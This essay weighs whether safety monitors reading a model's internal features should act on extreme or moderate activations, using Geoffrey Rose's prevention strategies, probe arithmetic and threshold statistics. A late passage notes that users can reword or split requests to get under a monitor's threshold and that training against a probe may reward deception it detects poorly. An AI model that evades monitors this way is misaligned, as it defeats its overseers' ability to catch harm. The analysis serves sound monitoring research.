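# Should safety monitors on internal features target extreme activations or the moderate range?

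## How monitors read a model's internal features

A safety monitor watches an AI model at work and raises an alarm, or takes some other step, when the model seems to be deceiving someone or helping with something harmful. Many monitors read the text of the user's request, the model's answer and sometimes the reasoning in between. Others read the numbers the model computes internally on its way to an answer. These internal monitors need little extra computation, because the model has to compute those numbers anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google now runs some of them on the Gemini models the public uses.

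An internal monitor usually combines its readings into one number and acts when that number passes a threshold. High readings are rare, and one objection to this design is that most of a concept's influence on a model may come from the far more common lower readings.

### Tokens, activations and features

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and each layer updates the list by adding its output to it. The list after the last layer determines which token is likely to come next.

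Single entries in the list often have no clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for directions, which combine all the entries in fixed proportions. A feature is a direction that tends to stand for one recognisable concept, and its strength at a given token is how far the activations point along that direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls this picture a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and lists concepts that models represent in more tangled ways.

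Nobody knows the directions in advance. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned set:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here x is the list of activations at one token. The baseline b is a list of the same length that stays the same for every token. Each dᵢ is the direction of feature i, also fixed once training ends. The number fᵢ is the strength of feature i at this token, and Σ means "add these up over all the features". To get fᵢ, the autoencoder takes a weighted sum of the entries of x, adds a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. Training balances keeping the sum close to x against keeping the total of the strengths small. The pressure for small strengths leaves most features at exactly zero on most tokens.

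Bricken and colleagues mainly studied a set of 4,096 features extracted from a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted up to about 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, and found fewer than 300 active on an average token. Since most activations are zero, the important comparison is among the nonzero ones. Here, an activation is extreme if it is in the top one percent of a feature's nonzero values, and moderate if it is nonzero but below that. The moderate range is therefore very wide and includes values barely above zero.

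Training doesn't label features, so researchers usually name each one by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. The name therefore fits strong activations best. Bricken and colleagues measured this effect for a feature that responds to Arabic script. Arabic text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25% among the faintest activations to 98% among activations above 5. Templeton and colleagues saw the same loss of precision at low strengths in Claude 3 Sonnet. They also found features for lying, deception and power-seeking, but warned against reading much into their presence, because a model can represent lying without itself producing lies.

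A feature's strength also depends on the autoencoder that produced it, and Barez and colleagues describe several faults in autoencoders. The training penalty can shrink a feature's value even where the concept is plainly present, though newer designs reduce this. A general feature can also stay at zero because a narrower one has absorbed part of its direction. For example, a feature for "starts with S" may not activate on the word "short" because a separate feature for "short" activates instead. Finally, if the same autoencoder is trained twice from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features match.

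### Probes, thresholds and errors

A probe skips the dictionary of features. It is a small classifier that researchers train on activations from examples they have already labelled, say honest and deceptive answers. The simplest sort, the linear probe, computes

score = w·x + b

where x is again the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, one for each entry of x, and w·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. (This b is a single number and has nothing to do with the baseline above.) A long message yields one such score per token, and some rule has to turn them into one, for instance by taking the mean or the maximum.

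A probe can be trained on very little data. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues took a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off. They ran it on short exchanges in which a person asks whether the assistant is doing something dangerous and the assistant answers yes or no. They set w to the average activations for "yes" minus the average for "no", and the resulting score separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Barez and colleagues stress that a result like this shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

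The threshold is the score above which the monitor acts. Wherever it lies, the monitor makes two sorts of mistake, and a table of counts shows both. Suppose 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful (the figures are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags, here 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 1%. Even at 1%, false alarms outnumber true ones by 99 to 60 because harmless conversations are far more common than harmful ones, so operators want strict thresholds. When Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds, they weighted false alarms on ordinary harmless traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

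Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so people often report AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is a poor guide to performance at any one threshold. The table above is compatible with an AUROC anywhere from 0.594 to 0.996, depending on how the scores fall within each cell. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, a linear probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs with the threshold set for 2% false positives, and 18.9% with it set for 1%.

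### A strong feature and a high score

It is easy to slide from "the probe's score is high" to "the deception feature is firing hard". The two can come apart, and the algebra shows how. Put the autoencoder's sum in place of x in the probe's formula and the score becomes

score ≈ constant + Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

which is a weighted sum of feature strengths. The weight on each feature, w·dᵢ, depends on how closely its direction lines up with the probe's. Take a probe with a threshold of 9 that gives a weight of 1 to each of six features, and let the constant be zero. Five of them at a strength of 2 make a score of 10 and set off the alarm. The sixth alone at a strength of 8 does not, even if 8 is the highest value anyone has recorded for it. A probe can also draw on whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, which in Claude 3 Sonnet was up to 35% of the variation in the activations.

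Some monitors compute this sum explicitly. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a probe that rescales many feature strengths by their typical sizes, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds them up. It applies a threshold to the total, meant to flag at most 5% of harmless prompts. Other designs rely even less on any single feature. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a probe that reads six layers of the model at once, across all the tokens of the last exchange. After each step an agent takes, they ask the agent a question, such as whether it did anything the user had not asked for. They fill in "Yes" and then "No" as the answer, and use the difference between the two scores.

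There may be no single deception feature to monitor. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while matching probes to types of deception in hindsight improved it by 0.108. In a 2025 post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders did clearly worse than plain linear probes at detecting harmful intent in user prompts. In an exchange that the interpretability researcher Sam Marks copied under the post, a member of the team thought the autoencoders had missed the right concepts, either because they were poor or because the model doesn't really represent "harmful intent" as one concept. Marks thought that even a perfect autoencoder might not give probes much advantage. On either view, a probe's score for harmful intent is a poor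 guide to the strength of any particular feature.

One percent also causes confusion because it refers to two unrelated things. An extreme activation is in the top 1% of a feature's nonzero values, while a 1% false-positive rate means that the monitor flags 1% of harmless messages. Suppose a monitor watches one feature and scores each message by the feature's highest value. Suppose also that messages are 500 tokens long and the feature is nonzero on one harmless token in 1,000. A 1% false-positive rate then allows one false alarm per 100 harmless messages, or 50,000 tokens, and the feature is nonzero on about 50 of those tokens. The threshold is therefore at roughly the top 2% of the feature's nonzero values on harmless traffic, which is already in the moderate range. It would be lower if high values tended to fall in the same messages, if the feature were rarer, or if messages were shorter,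 and higher if the feature were more common.

### The argument against threshold monitors

The case that such monitors look in the wrong place has four steps:

1. Most of a feature's total effect on a model's outputs comes from moderate activations.
2. Risk is proportional to that effect.
3. A threshold monitor acts only on extreme readings.
4. So a threshold monitor misses most of the risk.

The pattern comes from public health, where the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose contrasted treating the few people at highest risk with lowering everyone's risk a little.

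The claim about moderate activations concerns their total effect. Checking it requires multiplying how often the feature reaches each level by how much the outputs change when it does, then comparing the sum for the top one percent of activations with the sum for the rest. Measuring the change in outputs requires an intervention. Bricken and colleagues, for example, set their Arabic-script feature to zero and looked at which of the model's predictions got worse. A shortcut is to assume that the effect is proportional to the activation, so that only frequencies and activation strengths are needed. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used a measure of this kind, called contribution to expected value, on a neuron in an image-recognition model. Bricken and colleagues make a strong case that larger activations have larger effects in a one-layer model, but say that there is no conclusive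 argument for bigger models. Templeton and colleagues write that the largest activations have the most impact on behaviour. If they mean the impact on each token, many moderate activations could still have a larger total effect than a few extreme ones.

Risk is proportional to effect only if each unit of influence carries the same expected harm, whether the feature's total influence is weak or strong. Ten tokens on which a deception feature slightly affects the output would together have to be as dangerous as one token on which its effect is ten times as large. The dose-response curve, with harm plotted against influence, would be a straight line through zero, with no harmless amount of influence and no sudden jump in harm. Weak and strong activations would also have to represent the same thing, and they may not. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet seems to respond weakly to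 other San Francisco landmarks, and a deception feature could similarly respond weakly to a novel with a liar in it.

Whether a monitor acts only on extreme readings depends on its design and on where its operators set the threshold. A monitor that watches one feature acts only on extremes if its threshold is at or above the 99th percentile of that feature's nonzero values. A probe does so if its score passes the threshold only when some feature is at its own extreme. In both cases, readings below the threshold must also have no effect, which rules out a second look at doubtful cases or a tally that builds up over a conversation.

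The premises are based on token-by-token counts of activations, but a monitor stops or reports whole messages and conversations. If a deceptive conversation contains 400 moderate activations and one extreme one, an alarm on the extreme one covers all 401, provided it goes off before the harm is done. The conclusion that the monitor misses most of the risk therefore needs another premise, that most of the risky moderate activations occur in conversations that never set off the alarm or set it off too late.

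## Rose's two strategies of prevention and the objections to them

In 1985 Geoffrey Rose, a heart disease researcher at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, published a paper about two questions that doctors tend to confuse: why one person falls ill while another stays well, and why one population has much more of a disease than another. The arithmetic in the argument against threshold monitors comes from that paper. Rose also made claims that went beyond the arithmetic, and epidemiologists have since tested and disputed much of his case.

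### Causes of cases and causes of incidence

Rose compared the blood pressures of middle-aged men in two groups, Kenyan nomads and London civil servants. Blood pressure varied by about the same proportion within each group, perhaps for the same, mainly genetic, reasons. But the whole London distribution was higher than the Kenyan one, so hypertension was common in London and absent among the nomads. Even a full explanation of why some civil servants have higher blood pressure than others might not explain why London has so much hypertension. In Rose's terms, the factors that make one Londoner's blood pressure higher than another's are causes of cases, while those that raise the blood pressure of Londoners in general are causes of incidence, the rate at which new cases appear in a population.

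A cause that reaches everyone is very hard to find by comparing individuals. Rose imagined a country where everybody smokes 20 cigarettes a day. Researchers there who compared lung cancer patients with healthy people would find no difference in smoking and would conclude that lung cancer is a genetic disease. In one sense they would be right, because only inherited susceptibility would distinguish the sick from the healthy. Rose also gave a real example. In Scotland, where all the drinking water is soft, local death rates from heart disease have no visible relation to how soft it is. Across the United Kingdom, where the water varies much more, softness and death rates are clearly correlated. Rose said only that soft water might be harmful.

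### The two strategies and the prevention paradox

The high-risk strategy uses screening to find susceptible people and then protects them. If it works, it cuts off the top end of the risk distribution. The population strategy acts on the causes of incidence to shift the whole distribution down.

Rose saw several advantages in the high-risk strategy. The treatment suits the person who gets it, which motivates both patient and doctor. In one trial, he and his colleagues screened about 20,000 London civil servants, picked out some 1,500 smokers with other signs of high risk, and counselled a random half of them to stop smoking. The results were excellent, and Rose thought this was because the men knew they had a special reason to stop. Targeting also directs scarce medical time to the people who need it most. And if a treatment is equally risky for everyone, the balance of benefit and harm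 is best for those with the most to gain.

Rose also saw serious drawbacks to screening. Doctors have to repeat it, because a person's cholesterol changes over a lifetime, and the people who come forward are often those least at risk. Screening turns up large numbers of borderline people for whom there is no suitable treatment. It leaves the causes of the disease in place, so every generation has to be screened again. People also have to eat, drink or smoke differently from everyone around them.

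Prediction was also weak. In the UK Heart Disease Prevention Project, the 2% of men at highest risk, who had both the usual risk factors and early signs of heart disease, suffered 12% of the heart attacks over the next five years. But 78% of these men had no heart attack in that time.

Rose used figures on Down's syndrome to show why treating only those at high risk can miss most cases:

| Mother's age | Share of all births | Risk per 1,000 births | Share of all cases |
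|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 78% | 0.7 | 51% |
| 30–34 | 16% | 1.3 | 20% |
| 35–39 | 5% | 3.7 | 16% |
| 40–44 | 0.95% | 13.1 | 11% |
| 45 and over | 0.05% | 34.6 | 2% |

The number of cases a group contributes is its size multiplied by its risk. Mothers under 30 contribute 0.78 × 0.7, or about 0.55 cases for every 1,000 births in the population. Mothers of 40 and over contribute about 0.14. The younger mothers therefore have about four times as many cases, although a mother of 45 has about 50 times their risk. Rose concluded that many people at small risk may produce more cases than a few people at high risk. He thought this was common but did not present it as a law.

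The table shows where cases arise, but not that they can be prevented there, and the younger mothers have no harmful exposure that a health service could reduce. To argue that such prevention is possible, Rose turned to blood pressure. Using data from the Framingham Study, a long-running American study of heart disease, he estimated that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 mm Hg would cut the mortality attributable to it by about 30%.

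A population strategy targets the causes of a disease, and once a habit such as not smoking becomes normal, keeping it up takes little effort. However, a measure that does a great deal for a population may do very little for each person who takes part. Rose called this the prevention paradox, and it is the strategy's main drawback. Most people who wear a seat belt, for example, would have come to no harm without it. People therefore have little reason to take part, and doctors who urge their patients to stop smoking get discouraged when only 5 or 10% succeed.

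Rose wanted to use both strategies and thought they seldom had to compete. But he considered the high-risk strategy a temporary measure, needed only while the causes of incidence remain unknown or uncontrollable, and he wanted the search for those causes to come first.

Both approaches seem to have worked against heart disease. *The impact of clinical and population strategies on coronary heart disease mortality* (Ahmadi and Lanphear, 2022) combined 22 studies covering 500 million people. It attributed 48% of the fall in coronary deaths to the population strategy (range 19 to 73%) and 42% to the clinical one (range 25 to 56%). The clinical strategy included medical care in general, so the result doesn't directly compare screening with shifting the distribution.

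*Decline in Coronary Mortality in Sweden between 1986 and 2002* gives a breakdown more relevant to Rose's question. Falling cholesterol among people without heart disease accounted for 53.7% of the drop in deaths, while cholesterol-lowering drugs for such people accounted for only 2.3%. However, fewer than a tenth of the healthy people with raised cholesterol were taking the drugs, so the Swedish figures are weak evidence of what a larger high-risk programme could have achieved.

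### Better prediction strengthens targeting

Rose's comparison assumed that doctors would select patients by a single measurement, such as cholesterol. Doctors now combine age, sex, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol and other factors into one estimate of risk. Manuel, Lim and colleagues (2006), in *Revisiting Rose*, asked what this does to his conclusion. They took survey data on 6,760 Canadian adults and estimated how many coronary deaths three policies would prevent in Canada over ten years:

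| Policy | Share of people treated | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Lower everyone's cholesterol by 2% | Everyone | 5,160 |
| Give statins to people with cholesterol above 6.2 mmol/l | 11.1% | 15,500 |
| Give statins to people at high overall risk, following New Zealand's guidelines | 12.9% | 35,800 |

The two statin policies treat similar numbers of people, but the one that selects them by overall risk prevents more than twice as many deaths, because coronary risk in Canada was fairly concentrated. More than half of the adults had less than a 0.1% chance of dying of heart disease within ten years. Together they accounted for 0.5% of the expected deaths, so lowering their risk would prevent almost none.

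The size of the gap depends on assuming that everyone offered statins takes them and that everyone's cholesterol falls by 2%. Manuel and colleagues calculated that the 2% reduction would match the New Zealand policy if only 16% of those offered statins took them. A study of 21 countries had observed a reduction of about 2% over a decade. If the benefit grows in proportion, everyone's cholesterol would have to fall by about 14% to match full use of statins, and Manuel and colleagues considered even 10% optimistic. They did not say which approach was better and recommended using both. The New Zealand policy also benefited because people who already had heart disease accounted for 35% of the predicted deaths, and diagnosing existing disease is much easier than predicting who will develop it.

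Defenders of Rose can answer that better targeting still leaves the causes of disease unchanged. Dockweiler, Westfeld and Schulenkorf (2026), in *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention*, make this point about chatbots that tailor health advice to each user. Such a chatbot may learn that a user lives where alcohol is easy to get and adjust its advice, but the alcohol remains just as easy to get. They call this an algorithmic prevention paradox, in which the system's capacity to change the causes of incidence shrinks as the advice fits each person better. So far the argument is conceptual, with four proposed tests and no data. It also doesn't show that targeting prevents fewer cases, only that the need for targeting will persist.

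The Canadian figures are relevant to monitors because a single feature is like a cholesterol reading, while a probe, which adds up many feature strengths, is like the overall risk estimate. Two-thirds of the people selected under the New Zealand guidelines were at high overall risk even though their cholesterol, the one factor Rose's doctors would have measured, was below the 6.2 cut-off. A threshold on a good combined score can therefore catch many cases in which no single reading is extreme. Rose's objection applies most strongly to a threshold on a single feature.

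### Small harms to everyone

If a measure reaches millions of people who would have been fine anyway, even a rare side effect can cancel its benefits. Rose cited clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug that the World Health Organization tested in a large trial. The drug seems to have killed more people than it saved, although fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 each year. He warned that harms this rare may be hard or impossible to detect, even when they determine whether a mass programme does more good than harm.

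*The relative merits of population based and targeted prevention strategies* (Zulman, Vijan and colleagues, 2008) compares the two approaches in a simulation of more than 100 million Americans aged 30 or over with no history of cardiovascular disease. Treating everyone with a moderately intensive intervention prevented 1.87 million heart attacks and other cardiovascular events over five years, or one for every 62 people treated. Treating only the quarter of people at highest overall risk prevented 1.56 million, or one for every 19 people treated.

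Multiplying those figures for events prevented by people treated per event gives about 116 million people treated in the universal programme and 30 million in the targeted one. The universal programme treats 86 million more people to prevent 310,000 more events. If the treatment does harm as serious as a cardiovascular event to more than about one person in 280, the targeted programme has the greater net benefit. Zulman and colleagues likewise found that a small degree of harm greatly increased the advantage of targeting, and that less accurate risk predictions reduced it only modestly.

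The same simulation supports Rose when the measure is harmless. A mild public health campaign with no side effects prevented 0.75 million events, nearly as many as the 0.79 million prevented by treating the quarter of people with the highest LDL cholesterol. Rose distinguished between removing an abnormal exposure, such as tobacco smoke or polluted air, and adding something new, such as a drug. He thought removal could be presumed safe, but anyone who wanted to add something had to produce evidence of safety. *Combating Disease Mongering*, a 2006 essay, criticizes medicine for losing sight of these warnings after accepting Rose's argument about the bell curve.

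An AI developer faces a similar choice. Removing deceptive examples from a model's training data takes away an exposure, whereas steering (adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model runs) introduces a new intervention into every conversation, nearly all of them harmless. Rose's presumption of safety applies only loosely even to removing examples, because this can also take away something useful, such as the ability to recognise a lie.

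### Whether distributions move as a whole

The population strategy is most attractive if the average and the extremes move together. Rose and Simon Day tested this on 52 populations in 32 countries in *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals* (1990). The average blood pressure of a population correlated at 0.85 with the share of people who had hypertension. For body mass index and obesity the correlation was 0.94, for alcohol intake and heavy drinking 0.97, and for salt 0.78. They concluded that such distributions "move up and down as a whole".

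The correlations alone don't establish that conclusion. Heavy drinkers raise the average, so some correlation between average and extremes is built in. A distribution can also spread out as its average rises, and the average will still predict the upper end. *Association between population mean and distribution of deviance in demographic surveys* (Razak, Subramanian and colleagues, 2018) repeated the analysis for body mass index in about 524,000 women from 65 low- and middle-income countries and looked at both ends of the distribution. Average body mass index accounted for more than 90% of the variation between countries in obesity, but only about 40% of the variation in severe thinness. For each extra unit of average body mass index, obesity was 4.2 percentage points more common and severe thinness only 0.32 points less common. The contrast between the two ends remained when the researchers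 left the extreme cases out of the average.

The main reason seems to be that the distribution widens as its average rises. Razak, Corsi and Subramanian (2013), in *Change in the Body Mass Index Distribution for Women*, had already found this in 37 countries, where heavier groups gained weight faster than lighter ones. The standard deviation rose by about 0.3 for each one-unit increase in the average.

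An invented example shows how tracking only the average can underestimate both obesity and underweight. If BMI is normally distributed with an average of 23 and a standard deviation of 4, then 4% of people are above 30, the threshold for obesity. If the average rises to 25, that share becomes 10.6% with the same standard deviation, or 13.9% if the standard deviation also rises to 4.6. The share below 18.5, the threshold for underweight, falls from 13% to 5.2% with the same standard deviation, but only to 7.9% with the larger one.

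Because the shape of the distribution changed, Penman and Johnson (2006), in *The Changing Shape of the Body Mass Index Distribution Curve*, doubted that the population strategy is the best one for obesity. Other conditions may fit Rose's account better. *Early childhood linear growth faltering in low-income and middle-income countries*, an analysis of surveys from 64 countries, treats the slowing of growth after birth as a condition of the whole population, in which the entire distribution of height for age moves down. Researchers therefore have to measure whether the distribution shifts or stretches in each case.

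Razak and colleagues distinguished risk factors that are harmless at low levels from those that are not, a distinction that also helps with AI features. Lowering average cholesterol is worthwhile even if the spread changes, because low cholesterol does no known harm, but lowering average body weight would hurt people who are already thin. A feature that responds to deception may be more like body weight, because a model must also represent lying to summarise a novel or spot a fraud.

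### Who gains from measures for everyone

In 2008, the public health researchers Katherine Frohlich and Louise Potvin criticised Rose on the grounds that measures that raise average health may do least for the people who need them most. As Dockweiler and colleagues summarise it, people who are already well off are often better able to benefit from a public measure, so the gap between them and everyone else can grow. *Settings, populations, and time* gives the other half of the criticism, that a measure for the whole population may leave the underlying causes untouched. Frohlich and Potvin recommended giving special attention to vulnerable populations, meaning groups whose shared social position puts them "at higher risk of risks".

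McLaren, McIntyre and Kirkpatrick replied in 2010 that Rose's strategy need not increase inequality. Much depends on how much individual effort a measure requires. Advice to eat less salt helps those who have the time, money and confidence to follow it, but if bakers put less salt in all bread, everyone who buys bread benefits. The poor may even gain more if they started with a higher intake. The criticism is therefore strong against campaigns that rely on individual effort, but much weaker against changes to people's surroundings.

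The corresponding worry for a model is that a change in training improves its behaviour on common requests but does little for rare ones, such as those in a language with little training data. The average rate of harmful answers could fall sharply while the rate in the worst groups of conversations stayed the same.

### Treating the middle

Rose wanted to shift the causes that act on everyone, and never proposed screening and treating a larger share of the population one by one. *The pseudo-high-risk prevention strategy* (Chiolero, Paradis and Paccaud, 2015) argues that lowering the cut-off for treatment, on the grounds that most cases come from people at moderate risk, misreads him.

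Their examples come from changes in medical definitions. In 2003, American guidelines introduced a category of prehypertension, which covered 40% of men and 23% of women, on top of the 27% of adults who already had hypertension. A later change to the statin cut-off made 49% of Americans aged 45 to 75 eligible. Doctors also diagnose many people with prediabetes, probably fewer than half of whom develop diabetes.

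Extending treatment to people at lower risk reduces the average benefit per person, because equal rises in a risk factor often multiply risk rather than add a fixed amount to it. If each extra 20 mm Hg of blood pressure doubles a person's risk, from 2% to 4% to 8%, then lowering the pressure of someone at 8% by 20 mm Hg removes four percentage points of risk. The same treatment removes only two points for someone at 4%, with the same side effects. Chiolero and colleagues conclude that the wider programme has the problems of the high-risk strategy on a larger scale and none of the advantages of the population strategy. It requires thresholds, tests and follow-up for a large part of the population, and it leaves the causes of disease unchanged.

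Their argument is strongest when people in the middle get the same treatment as people at the top. Chiolero and colleagues make an exception for the polypill, a combination of low-dose drugs for everyone over 55, because it needs almost no testing. Another answer is to examine the middle group more closely before treating anyone in it. *Polygenic risk scores in cardiovascular risk prediction* modelled this for 100,000 British adults, of whom 23,973 were at intermediate risk. A genetic test moved 3,115 of them into the high-risk group, and about 357 of those would have a heart attack, stroke or similar event within ten years. That would add 7.1% to the events already found in the high-risk group.

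Any procedure that labels more people as high-risk will catch more cases, so a gain like that needs a fair comparison. *Combined clinical, metabolomic, and polygenic scores for cardiovascular risk prediction* (2025) therefore also compares its extra tests with lowering the cut-off on the ordinary risk score until that score alone selects the same number of people. The same comparison would suit a monitor that sends doubtful conversations to a second check.

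This objection applies to lowering a monitor's threshold to take in moderate scores, which is a pseudo-high-risk strategy. Operators still have to screen every conversation and investigate each alarm. They also get many more false alarms, and the model behaves as before. Even if most harm occurs at moderate scores, that alone doesn't justify lowering the threshold.

### What an individual's risk is

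Many people find Rose's conclusion hard to accept even when they follow the arithmetic. In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, the philosopher Stephen John describes an epidemiologist who praised population strategies in a talk, then complained afterwards that the police had fined a friend for driving just over 80 on the motorway when they could have been chasing reckless young drivers. John's preferred explanation is that there are good moral reasons both to help those in the greatest danger and to prevent as much harm as possible, and that the two can conflict. Another explanation is that people are bad at this kind of reasoning.

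If individual risk matters morally, it needs a clear meaning, and John asks whether calculating it is like measuring blood pressure. It may not be, because two devices that measure a man's blood pressure correctly should agree, while two good risk calculators can give him 5% and 12% if only one accounts for his family history. Both figures can be right about the groups they describe, and nothing inside the man determines which is his own risk. Chiolero and colleagues similarly point out that such tools can accurately estimate how many people in a group will fall ill without being able to identify which ones.

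Rose came across the difficulty in his own case. He had low levels of every known risk factor and used to joke that he would be very surprised to die suddenly. He then realised that heart disease was by far the most common cause of death even for a man like him in a Western population.

A risk estimate can still help a health service decide whom to treat if, for example, about ten in every hundred people with an estimate of 10% fall ill. But who counts as high-risk or low-risk then depends partly on what the calculator includes. A better calculator can move cases from the "low-risk" group to the "high-risk" one without any change in the patients, which is roughly what happened when Canadian doctors could consider more than cholesterol. So the claim that most harm comes from moderate cases always depends on how risk is measured. A weak probe gives many harmful conversations moderate scores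 because it can't distinguish them from harmless ones.

### What the "population" is for a monitor

Rose's populations were groups of people. For a monitor, "population" could mean the tokens in a conversation, all the conversations in a model's traffic, or the dispositions that training gives the model.

The tokens of a conversation are more like repeated blood pressure readings from one patient than a population of people who each have a small risk, because tokens don't do harm separately. A doctor with 400 slightly raised readings from the same man should treat him as one patient with persistently raised blood pressure. Many moderate activations in one conversation are therefore a reason to combine them well, which would improve the high-risk strategy without replacing it.

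Rose's arithmetic fits best when the population is all of a model's conversations. Each conversation has some chance of doing harm, and an operator could in principle draw up a table like the one for Down's syndrome, with bands of scores in place of mothers' ages. The high-risk strategy stops or reviews the conversations with the highest scores. A population strategy changes all of them, for instance by adding an instruction to the model or steering it throughout. Nearly all of those conversations are harmless, so this strategy has the same problem as clofibrate, in that a small loss of quality in each of a billion conversations could outweigh the harm prevented in a few thousand.

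A model's causes of incidence, in Rose's sense, lie mostly in its training. The training data and rewards shape how the model tends to behave in every conversation, much as a national diet shapes cholesterol levels across a country. The equivalent of comparing London and Kenya would be comparing two versions of a model, or two models with different training.

Monitors are badly placed to notice causes of this kind. Researchers commonly build a probe by contrasting harmful examples with harmless ones from the same model, as an epidemiologist contrasts patients with healthy people. Suppose that they get the weights by subtracting one group's average activations from the other's, and that new training adds the same list of numbers, s, to the activations in every example. Then s appears in both averages and cancels out:

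(average of harmful + s) − (average of harmless + s) = average of harmful − average of harmless

A new probe built on the new model would have the same weights and separate the two groups equally well, so it would not reveal that the whole model had shifted. The old probe with its old threshold could reveal the shift, because every score would change by w·s, and if w·s were positive, the share of flagged conversations would rise. This comparison works only if the probe's direction still means the same thing after the new training.

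Some of the problems Rose saw in preventing disease among people are easier to avoid with models. Rose worried about people who do not come for screening, lose interest or forget their tablets. A monitor can screen every conversation, and a change to a model's weights affects every conversation that uses them. Rose also complained that screening forecasts disease poorly. Screening for heart disease tries to predict an illness years ahead, and the outcome depends partly on chance events that have not happened yet. A monitor scoring an answer that already contains a lie is making a diagnosis, so its accuracy is not limited by the difficulty of forecasting.

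Differences in severity also weaken the comparison. Rose counted each birth or death as one case, but the harms that monitors look for range from a flattering remark to help with a weapon that could kill thousands. If the worst harms come mainly with high scores, the top of the distribution could hold most of the expected harm even if the middle holds most of the cases. If the worst harms come with middling scores, the middle could hold most of the expected harm. Counting cases cannot show which is true.

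Another difference is that users and models can adapt to a monitor, whereas blood pressure doesn't respond to the threshold doctors choose. A user whose request is refused can reword it, split it across several conversations or try many versions until one gets through. Training a model to avoid setting off a probe may reward honest behaviour, but it may equally reward deception that the probe detects poorly. Either kind of adaptation moves harm from above the threshold to below it. Measurements of where the harm lay before the monitor began to intervene may therefore no longer be accurate, and users and models can adapt again each time the operators lower the threshold.

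## How much harm lies below a threshold

Rose found where cases arise by multiplying the size of each age group by its risk. The same calculation works for a monitor's scores, and it needs two curves. The first, f(x), gives how common each score x is. The second, r(x), gives the average harm that goes with an item at that score. The share of all harm that lies above a threshold t is then

share above t = ∫ₜ^∞ f(x) r(x) dx ÷ ∫ f(x) r(x) dx

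where the second integral covers every score. So and Sham (2010), in *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants*, do this for genetic tests with a graph. They line people up from lowest to highest risk and plot each person's risk. The share of cases among the riskiest fifth is the area under the last fifth of the curve, divided by the whole area.

Moderate values are far more common than extreme ones, and the argument against threshold monitors relies mainly on this difference in f. But r may rise faster than f falls, in which case most of the harm is still at extreme values.

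### Normally distributed scores

Suppose that the scores of all conversations follow a normal distribution, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that harmful conversations are rare and equally serious, and that each extra standard deviation of score multiplies the chance of harm by the same factor. Then r(x) is proportional to e^(βx), where β measures how steeply risk rises. Leaving out constants, the product of the two curves is

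e^(−x²/2) · e^(βx) = e^(β²/2) · e^(−(x − β)²/2)

The first factor on the right doesn't depend on x, so it cancels when we divide one integral by the other. The remaining factor is a normal curve of the same width, centred on β instead of 0. So the harmful conversations have the same spread of scores as the rest, but their mean is β standard deviations higher.

A monitor that flags the top 1% has its threshold at 2.33, so its recall is Φ(β − 2.33), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The AUROC is the chance that a random harmful score exceeds a random harmless one. The gap between the two scores is normal with mean β and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is Φ(β/√2), as Austin and Steyerberg (2012) derive in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*.

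| β | Risk multiplied by, per standard deviation | Recall when flagging the top 1% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 9% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 37% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 20 | 75% | 0.98 |
| 4 | 55 | 95% | 0.998 |

The share of harmful conversations below the top 1% drops from more than nine in ten at β = 1 to one in four at β = 3. It is exactly half at β = 2.33, where the AUROC is 0.95. Under these assumptions, most harm lies below the top 1% if and only if the monitor's AUROC is under 0.95.

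In Rose's figures, mothers of 40 and over had 1% of the births and 13% of the Down's syndrome cases, which corresponds to a β of about 1.2. A normal curve with this β matches the figures only at that point. It would put 67% of cases among the oldest 22% of mothers, compared with 49% in Rose's figures.

Other medical data fit better. *Prediction and Interaction in Complex Disease Genetics* (Clayton, 2009) reports that in the Framingham study, the tenth of people with the highest predicted risk had 29.6% of the coronary disease. That implies a β of about 0.75, which predicts 46.2% of cases in the top fifth, and the actual figure was 46.6%. *Uncovering Clinical Risk Factors and Predicting Severe COVID-19 Cases* describes a somewhat stronger predictor, built on a large British health database. The top 5%, 10% and 20% of predicted risk accounted for 32.5%, 45.7% and 63.5% of COVID-19 deaths, close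 to the 33%, 47% and 64% that a β of 1.2 gives.

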